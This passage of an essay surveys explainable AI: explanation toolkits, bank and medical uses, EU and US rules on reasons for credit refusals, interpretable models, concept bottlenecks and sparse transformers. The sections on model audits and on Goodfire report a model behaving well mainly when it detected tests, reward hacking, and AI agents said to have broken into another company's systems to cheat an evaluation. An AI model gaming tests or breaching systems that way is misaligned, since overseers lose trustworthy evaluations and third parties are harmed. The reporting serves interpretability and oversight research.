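| Microsoft | InterpretML and the Responsible AI dashboard | Interpretable models, SHAP, DiCE counterfactuals |

A toolkit has to set every option that its user leaves blank. For example, if a SageMaker Clarify user does not provide a baseline, the software calculates one from the data. The user then gets SHAP scores without having chosen what the input is compared with. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26.5% said it was unclear how to choose a method's settings.

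### Banks

In a 2024 survey of British banks, insurers and other financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 81% of the firms that used AI used some explanation method, most often feature importance or Shapley values. Yet 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had supplied the models.

A bank that buys a model may be able to run it but not see its weights. The bank can then use only explanation methods that need just the model's outputs, such as LIME. The supplier could use methods that need the weights, but it doesn't deal with the applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her.

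### Why a code change looks risky

Software companies use AI to predict which changes to their code will cause an outage. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tried to explain these predictions to its engineers, who submit tens of thousands of changes a day.

Meta had earlier used logistic regression to predict which code changes would cause outages. This simple model gives each feature, such as the author's experience with that part of the code, a single weight, so engineers could see what raised the risk. Meta then trained language models to make predictions from the code itself. These predict outages much better, and blocking the riskiest 10% of changes would catch more than 40% of outages. But only about two changes in a thousand cause an outage, so nearly all the changes that the model flags are harmless, and an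 engineer whose work is blocked wants to know why. One explanation in Meta's tool was: "The DRS LLM predicts high risk based on diff content." A "diff" is a code change and DRS is the name of the risk score, so the engineer learned only that the model rated her change as risky because of something in the code.

The team tried to improve on this by highlighting the suspicious parts. When the model produces its score, the attention sublayers assign a weight to each token they draw on. The software averages these weights in the last layer, adds them up for each block of neighbouring changed lines, and highlights the two blocks with the highest totals. This takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes the weights anyway. The team chose not to have the model write an explanation, because the explanation might be made up.

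To test the highlights, engineers marked the lines that had caused real outages. The two highlighted blocks included at least one of these lines in 53.85% of cases and made up 26.28% of the changed lines on average. If a change has one faulty line, a random 26% of the lines would include it 26% of the time, so the highlights seem to locate faulty lines better than chance.

How much the highlights help is uncertain. The reported percentages fit a test set of only 26 changes, with 14 successes. If that is the number, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The study also compared the highlights with having none, not with a simple rule such as highlighting the longest blocks. That rule might have worked almost as well, because a block's total comes from its 20 highest-scoring lines, which favours long blocks.

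Of the 55 engineers who sent feedback, 48 were negative. The sample is small, and annoyed people are more likely to write in, but their comments identified specific faults. The software highlighted automatically generated code and common patterns that were unlikely to cause trouble. It also could not show whether a highlighted block had raised or lowered the predicted risk of the change, so an engineer might spend time checking lines that had lowered it.

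Liu and colleagues present the highlights as a guide to where to look, without claiming that they are faithful. An engineer can judge such a guide by whether she finds a fault where it points, which is a sensible standard for a company with records of its outages. The team has not yet measured whether the highlights help engineers prevent outages, the result that would matter most to Meta.

### Medicine

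Companies that sell software for reading medical images also tend to show doctors where to look. Lunit, a South Korean company, gives radiologists a heat map and an abnormality score for a chest X-ray. Whether that is enough depends on what the doctor still needs to know. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a heat map that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. A radiologist who had already seen the lesion would learn nothing from the map about the patient's risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next.

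American law gives some medical software companies a reason to explain their products' advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A program that recommends a drug and shows the guideline and test results behind its advice may qualify.

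Software that analyses medical images, such as a network that reads X-rays, cannot qualify for the exemption, however good its explanations are. It is a medical device, and the company has to show the regulator that it is safe and works. The exemption therefore gives companies a reason to provide explanations mostly where a doctor can check the advice against what she knows.

### Auditing a model before release

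Companies that develop language models now use explanation as part of safety testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

That September, Anthropic published a report, called a system card, with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It describes how researchers examined the model's activations before release to check whether the model behaved well only because it detected signs of a test. They found patterns of activations associated with artificial or suspicious situations, suppressed them, and ran the safety tests again. The model then misbehaved more often in some of them, so its good results had depended partly on detecting that the situations were not real.

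The auditors learned this by asking one question about the model's general behaviour, and they could check their conclusion by intervening. They did not have to explain any single answer the model gave.

An auditor needs access to do this kind of work. In an experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. One experiment with four teams can't show how much each kind of access contributed, but outsiders who test a commercial model can usually only send it prompts, like the fourth team.

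The obvious weakness of Anthropic's audit is that the company examined its own product with its own tools and decided what to publish. An outside company with the necessary skills could in principle do better.

### Goodfire and OpenAI

Goodfire, the start-up where Cammarata studies neurons, sells interpretability as a service. Its product, Silico, comes in versions for language models, the life sciences, and robotics and vision. Anthropic is one of Goodfire's investors.

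In September 2026, for example, Goodfire used openly published training data and software from Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, to trace a language model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. It then tested ways to remove the behaviour without losing what the training had improved. Another Goodfire project from that month, *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. Goodfire trained classifiers on the model's activations to detect this signal while the model runs.

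Like the classifiers for harmful prompts that Google DeepMind's team tested, these can flag cheating even if nobody understands why the model does it.

OpenAI had a pressing need for such tools. Goodfire recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's staff spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. During that period, its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times and considered a partnership or an acquisition. The Information reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

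*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that Goodfire declined to sell because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire and three other organisations, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use their own platform to analyse models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to check that training produces the intended behaviour.

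OpenAI presents the four as independent assessors, but Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and also objects that the four have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. The arrangement may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public weaker evidence because OpenAI is both the client and the company being assessed.

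The talks show that OpenAI would consider paying billions of dollars to try to understand its models better, but not that the methods work well enough to justify the price. OpenAI may have wanted Goodfire's staff as much as its results.

### What European law requires

Legal duties to provide explanations have had little influence on how researchers use explanation methods, though lenders already have such duties. Only three of the 34 people in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues had produced explanations to comply with regulations.

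In the European Union, the main duty to explain comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. People subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this means an explanation of their own case or only a general description of the system.

The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The formula or a description of every step would not be enough, so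 even a complete and accurate record of a network's activations would fail this test.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and there may be many for the same decision. If a higher income or a longer time at the same address would each have changed the decision, a company could mention only the income. That explanation would be true and easy to follow, but it would hide the role of her address.

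Companies sometimes refuse to explain a model because it is a trade secret. The court held that trade secrecy does not automatically defeat the customer's claim. The company has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

The GDPR right covers only decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court ruled in December 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. But a bank whose loan officers really weigh the score against other evidence may still fall outside the rule.

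Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some of those cases by giving people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* says this includes decisions in which a person takes part. AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms.

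It is less clear when the right takes effect. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the act in July 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of chapter III to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in chapter IX, which the summary does not list among the changes, so formally it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A refused applicant probably cannot rely on the right before December 2027.

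According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by that date have to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If courts apply the same exception to Article 86, a bank could keep using an old scoring model unchanged and never have to give applicants an explanation under that article.

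The article also requires less than its name suggests. The bank has to explain clearly the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It could tell an applicant that a loan officer had considered a score from the AI, and that her debts and short credit history had counted against her, without describing how the network produced the score.

### What an American lender has to tell a refused applicant

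The United States has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot simply tell her that her score was too low. According to the official commentary on the rule, the lender must give its actual reasons, and listing more than four is unlikely to help her.

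The rule dates from a time when lenders used scorecards, which give points for each fact about an applicant and add them up. According to the commentary, a lender can pick as the reasons the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. Lenders can also use other methods that give substantially similar results.

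These are two different baselines, and they can produce different notices. Suppose an applicant needs 150 points and has 110:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 34 | 4 | 55 | 25 |
| Debts | 20 | 40 | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Payment record | 45 | 50 | 5 | 48 | 3 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 30 | 15 | 25 | 10 |
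| Total | 110 | 154 | 44 | 163 | 53 |

If the lender lists the two largest shortfalls, the reasons are debts and length of credit history under the first method, and income and debts under the second. Both notices follow the commentary, and each is correct given its comparison. But the notice doesn't have to mention the comparison, so an applicant who receives the second one won't learn that her income was close to that of people who got the loan. If she raises her income to the average of all applicants, she will gain 25 points and still be 15 short.

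### When a lawful notice misleads

With a deep network, the lender has no points to compare. It has to use something like SHAP to estimate how much each factor contributed, so the notice can be wrong even if the lender acts in good faith. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that SHAP can give a high score to a feature that the model ignores. A lender that copied such a feature into the notice would break the rule, which requires the actual reasons. The notice would still look normal, so neither the applicant nor the lender would be likely to spot the error.

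The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the rule, warned of this problem in a 2022 circular. It said that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check whether the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible if the model is hard to interpret.

A notice can also be accurate and lawful but give the applicant a false idea of the model. The commentary allows a lender to name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

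Suppose a bank's network gives its best scores to people who have lived at the same address for two to ten years. Because of a pattern in the bank's old records, it gives lower scores to people who have stayed much longer. An applicant who has lived in her flat for 30 years receives a notice that gives "length of residence" as the main reason. The notice meets the rule because the network did use that factor. But she will probably assume that the bank thinks she moved in recently, and she may send it proof of her 30 years, even though her long stay lowered her score.

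She would also miss a possible ground for complaint. People who have lived somewhere for 30 years are mostly older, so the network may be using length of residence as a stand-in for age, which American lenders may consider only in limited ways. The bank could have revealed this with the kind of explanation the European court suggested, by telling her that she would have got the loan if she had lived in the flat for only five years.

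## Would understandable models or better testing serve people better?

The bank's notice misled the applicant because she could not see how the network treated length of residence. The bank could replace the network with a model simple enough for her to see that a long stay lowers the score. Or it could stop trying to explain the network and focus on testing whether the decisions are right.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

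In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for understandable models. She had worked on prediction problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and had not found a high-stakes one that needed a black-box model.

Rudin mainly criticises surrogates, which are simple second models that imitate a black box's outputs. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%. Software can catch those cases by running both models on the same person, but a surrogate can also give the same answers for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the outputs of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. The simple model used race, and ProPublica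 alleged that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The simple model would then have matched COMPAS's outputs but misdescribed how COMPAS produced them.

Complicated models also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error on a form is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If they could read the model, they would see the omission immediately.

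*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand a system and make more accurate decisions with it. The results from the radiologists who used heat maps support this, but the results of most of the other experiments with professionals don't.

### Rules and points

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of rules:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
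2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On records from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. A program called CORELS found them by minimising

$$\frac{\text{number of people misclassified}}{\text{number of people}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

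If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Searches like this can be extremely slow, but CORELS found the best list for these data in under a minute.

Many people may find the rules unfair, since the first one treats young men differently from young women. But a defendant can at least see the rule and object to it.

An additive model gives each feature its own contribution and adds them up:

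$$\text{score} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

The simplest kind is a points card. Rudin shows one for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It gives one point for at least two prior arrests and another for a longer record, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. Being 40 or older subtracts a point. The printed risks fit the formula

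$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,1 - \text{score}}}$$

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. With the same record, a 30-year-old scores 1 (50.0%) and a 45-year-old scores 0 (26.9%), so the effect of age is easy to see.

Larger additive models use curves instead of points. The bank's curve for length of residence would rise, stay high until ten years and then fall, so the applicant could find 30 years on it and see that her long stay had counted against her. The bank would still have to choose whom to compare her with when listing its main reasons, but it would no longer have to estimate what each fact contributed.

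A purely additive model can't learn that debts matter more when income is low unless its designer adds a term for that pair of features. A model with hundreds of features also has hundreds of curves, which nobody can take in at once.

### Do simple models lose accuracy?

Matching COMPAS's accuracy is weak evidence about deep networks, because COMPAS isn't a neural network. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could probably understand it if the company published it. The comparison does show that courts gained no accuracy from the program's secrecy or its 130 facts.

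When Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any fixed set of data. The team could read the models, which helped it find and correct errors in the data. Correcting those errors improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did. *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, published in Communications of the ACM, also cites research in which readable models matched black boxes on tables of data. This makes sense because the columns of a table, such as age or debts, already mean something, so a model has less need for many layers to build useful features.

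Readable models can also expose dangerous patterns. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that had been trained on hospital records and rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. If doctors used such a model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could die. In an additive model, the pattern appears as a negative number beside "asthma", which a doctor can question and a developer can change.

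A readable model lets people find faults, but they still have to notice them. In Kaur's study, data scientists missed faults even when they used a tool for readable models. People who saw the apartment model's weights were worse at correcting its mistake than people who didn't.

### Concept bottlenecks

A single pixel means almost nothing, so adding up a score for each pixel would not produce a readable model of an X-ray. A concept bottleneck model uses one network to estimate whether each item on a list of understandable concepts is present, such as fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart. A second model, which can be a simple weighted sum, predicts the diagnosis from those estimates. A radiologist can read the estimates, correct one she disagrees with, and see how the diagnosis changes. To train the model, people or software must label many images with the concepts.

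The explanation is accurate only if the estimates contain no information beyond the concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses a model that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even but has concepts for only two of the ten digits. If these are 3 and 4, the correct answer to both "Is it a 3?" and "Is it a 4?" is no for every other digit, so the second model could only guess whether those digits are odd or even. If all ten digits are equally common, it would be right at most 60% of the time.

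In practice such a model can do much better, because the first network passes on probabilities instead of yes/no answers. It might give a 9 a 0.04 probability of being a 3, and a 6 a probability of 0.01. The second model can learn that the higher probability usually means an odd digit. Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as the information about the final answer that is in the probabilities but not in the yes/no answers.

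Leakage can make a bad reason look like a good one. For example, the probability for "fluid in the lungs" might also carry information about which hospital took the X-ray. A radiologist would then see a medical reason for a diagnosis that was partly based on the hospital. If she saw no fluid and set the probability to zero, she would also remove the information about the hospital, and the diagnosis might change for a reason she couldn't see.

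Rounding every probability to yes or no removes much of this information but often lowers accuracy. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that irrelevant concepts can leak information even after rounding, presumably because a pattern of yes and no answers can serve as a code. Some designs also let information bypass the concepts, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts as another source of leakage.

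The underlying problem is that training rewards the first network for including each concept, but not for leaving out everything else. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses information theory to make this distinction. A longer list of concepts would reduce the need for hidden information, but experts may not be able to name everything useful in an X-ray.

### Language models with few connections

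Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible, but say that large language models have no known interpretable design. Two recent projects have tried to find one.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

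One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two in 40 tokens average only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for one bracket in 10 tokens. The researchers therefore predicted that the complete model would treat a long nested list as a simple one. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The correct prediction of this mistake is strong evidence for the explanation.

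Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the team doesn't expect them to match the best models. The team also hasn't found a way to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, though all three did simple jobs. Gao has since written, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that he accepts the downside of having to train a new model in order to get clean circuits.

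Even with a sparse model, researchers still have to extract each circuit, and *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) shows that this step can go wrong. In one test, a model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with a pronoun for the first person. The extraction used only sentences about a man and a woman, and it often found a circuit that chose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second person. That rule fails when both people have the same gender, but the complete model was right in 81% of those cases, so it must have been using a different rule. Drori blames the extraction method, not sparse training.

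Weight-sparse transformers may still be easier to study one weight at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of their nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

### A language model with a concept layer

Guide Labs, an AI company, built a concept bottleneck into a much larger language model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced the model in February. It has about 8 billion weights and learned from 1.35 trillion tokens. Just before the output, a concept layer splits the score of each possible token into parts:

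$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the score for token $y$, $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept accounts for. If the score for "goal" is 5, the concept "football" might contribute 3, the concept "news reports" 1.2, and the remainder 0.8. This is an additive model with concepts as its features. A user can weaken "football" and calculate the effect on the score exactly.

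Guide Labs' software labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts. According to the company's *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the model also learned concepts that nobody had labelled, including British spelling, typing errors, and the word "you" in six languages.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that a model with a built-in concept layer scores, on average, within about 10% of similar-sized open models on benchmarks. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the concept layer. In controlled comparisons, the layer caused a small penalty that did not grow as computing power increased about a thousandfold. This is encouraging, and the penalty is far smaller than that of sparse weights.

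But the layer makes much less of the model readable, because it comes after all the transformer's blocks, which remain as opaque as any others. It can show that the concept "football" made the word "goal" more likely, but not how the blocks identified football as the topic. Guide Labs acknowledges this limit, and also that a concept labelled "sports" could carry hidden information about gender.

### Testing instead of explaining

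According to Communications of the ACM, Cassie Kozyrkov, then Google's chief decision scientist, asked an audience in 2018 to choose between two spaceships. The first comes with exact equations for how it works but has never flown, while the second has flown successfully for years, though nobody knows how it works. Most people would probably choose the second.

Afroogh and 48 colleagues want experts in each field to set standard tests for AI, certify how well a system performs under stated conditions, keep records of its accuracy, and give other experts a way to challenge its outputs. Patients would rely on the system because their doctors do, just as they take acetaminophen (paracetamol) even though scientists don't fully understand how it works. Developers would still study what happens inside models, but nobody would present the results to users as reasons for a decision.

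The proposal combines certifying a system once with having an expert check every output. Certification takes far less work per decision but only measures how often the system is right. Expert checks could catch individual mistakes, but they save little work if checking an answer is as hard as producing it.

### Would a faithful explanation replace the model?

Rudin claims that a completely faithful explanation could replace the model it explains. Afroogh and colleagues add that if a simple model explains a network only partly, a third model has to explain how the two are related, a fourth has to explain the third, and so on forever.

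Rudin's claim is right about a surrogate for the whole network. If four lines of rules reproduce all of a bank's decisions, the bank should use the rules. But most people want an explanation of one decision. Suppose the bank's network uses 20 yes/no facts and refuses everyone who missed a payment last month, regardless of the other 19 facts. "You missed a payment last month" is then a faithful explanation of a refusal, and a complete one in the sense that no other fact could have changed the result. But it covers only half of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of facts, so it can't replace the network. Rudin herself notes that a readable model can be large while the explanation of each decision is small.

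Researchers can check an incomplete explanation of a network by testing the network, just as a driver can check a street map by driving around, so they don't need an endless chain of models that each explain the one before. Many explanations have failed such tests, and that is a much better reason for doubt than the worry about an endless chain.

Afroogh and colleagues argue more convincingly against asking experts to approve explanations. Experts who judge only whether an explanation sounds right may lend their authority to a false one.

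### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London compared opaque models to medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure how it works. Doctors have also done harm by following convincing theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because removing more tissue seemed certain to prevent more recurrences, until clinical trials showed that it did not.

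London concludes that when people don't know the causes of a disease well, accuracy matters more than explanation. If a readable model misses 12 of every 100 cancers and a black box misses 8, a hospital that insists on the readable model will miss four more of every 100. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls London's view a consistency argument, in which AI has to meet the same standard of evidence as other medical interventions.

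London also disagrees about the asthma case. People with asthma did die less often under the care they were getting, so the prediction was correct. The mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care, a task nobody had tested the model for. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks it has passed tests for, and hospitals to keep checking it afterwards.

This is a good answer if the tests are good enough. In a test on old records, the asthma pattern would have improved the model's score, because it made the predictions more accurate. A trial in which doctors used the model to choose who went to intensive care could have revealed the danger, but perhaps only after patients had died. A doctor could have spotted the negative number beside "asthma" before the trial began.

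A review of this debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but not for every medical AI system that lacks explanations. That seems right, since a doctor who makes the final decision can combine the AI's output with other evidence.

### What tests miss

Tests are weakest for rare cases. If a condition affects a share $r$ of patients, the chance that a random sample of $n$ patients includes at least one of them is

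$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

If a condition affects one patient in 10,000, a test on 3,000 patients has only a 26% chance of including a single case. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 patients, and one case would still reveal little about how well the AI handles the condition. Testers can look for rare cases deliberately, but only if they know which ones to look for.

New situations are even harder to test for. Rudin describes a network that used the word "portable" on X-rays, which identified the type of machine. Such a network could do well in every test at the hospital that trained it and fail when the hospital bought new machines. A drug's effect is more predictable because it does not depend on the hospital's equipment. Rudin makes the important concession that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this problem, but this is probably too optimistic, since heat maps can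 highlight such a word whether or not the network uses it.

Test results may make a language model look safer than it is in ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, behaved worse in some tests when researchers suppressed its internal signs that the situation was artificial. Medicines don't have this problem, because a tablet works the same way in a trial as at home.

### When a person is owed reasons

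Test results don't give an applicant who is refused credit a reason she can dispute. Credit records are tables, the kind of data on which readable models do best, so an additive model would probably be better for her than either a post-hoc explanation or more testing.

Rudin proposes that nobody be allowed to use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Even that would help, because a bank would have to try a readable model and show what it gained by choosing a black box. Companies that sell secret models would lose money, which Rudin considers the main obstacle.

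A patient with a suspicious X-ray has more to gain from careful testing of a network than from a simpler but less accurate model. The best network may be more accurate than any readable model, and doctors can often find out later whether the network was right.

In the hardest cases, both understandable models and testing run into problems. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read applicants' letters and references. The bank owes applicants reasons, but no equally capable language model is understandable, and the bank will never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. The bank could use the language model only to fill in a table of facts, such as salary and length of employment, and then use a points card to decide. If it also showed the applicant the table, she could correct a wrong salary before it led the bank to refuse her the loan.
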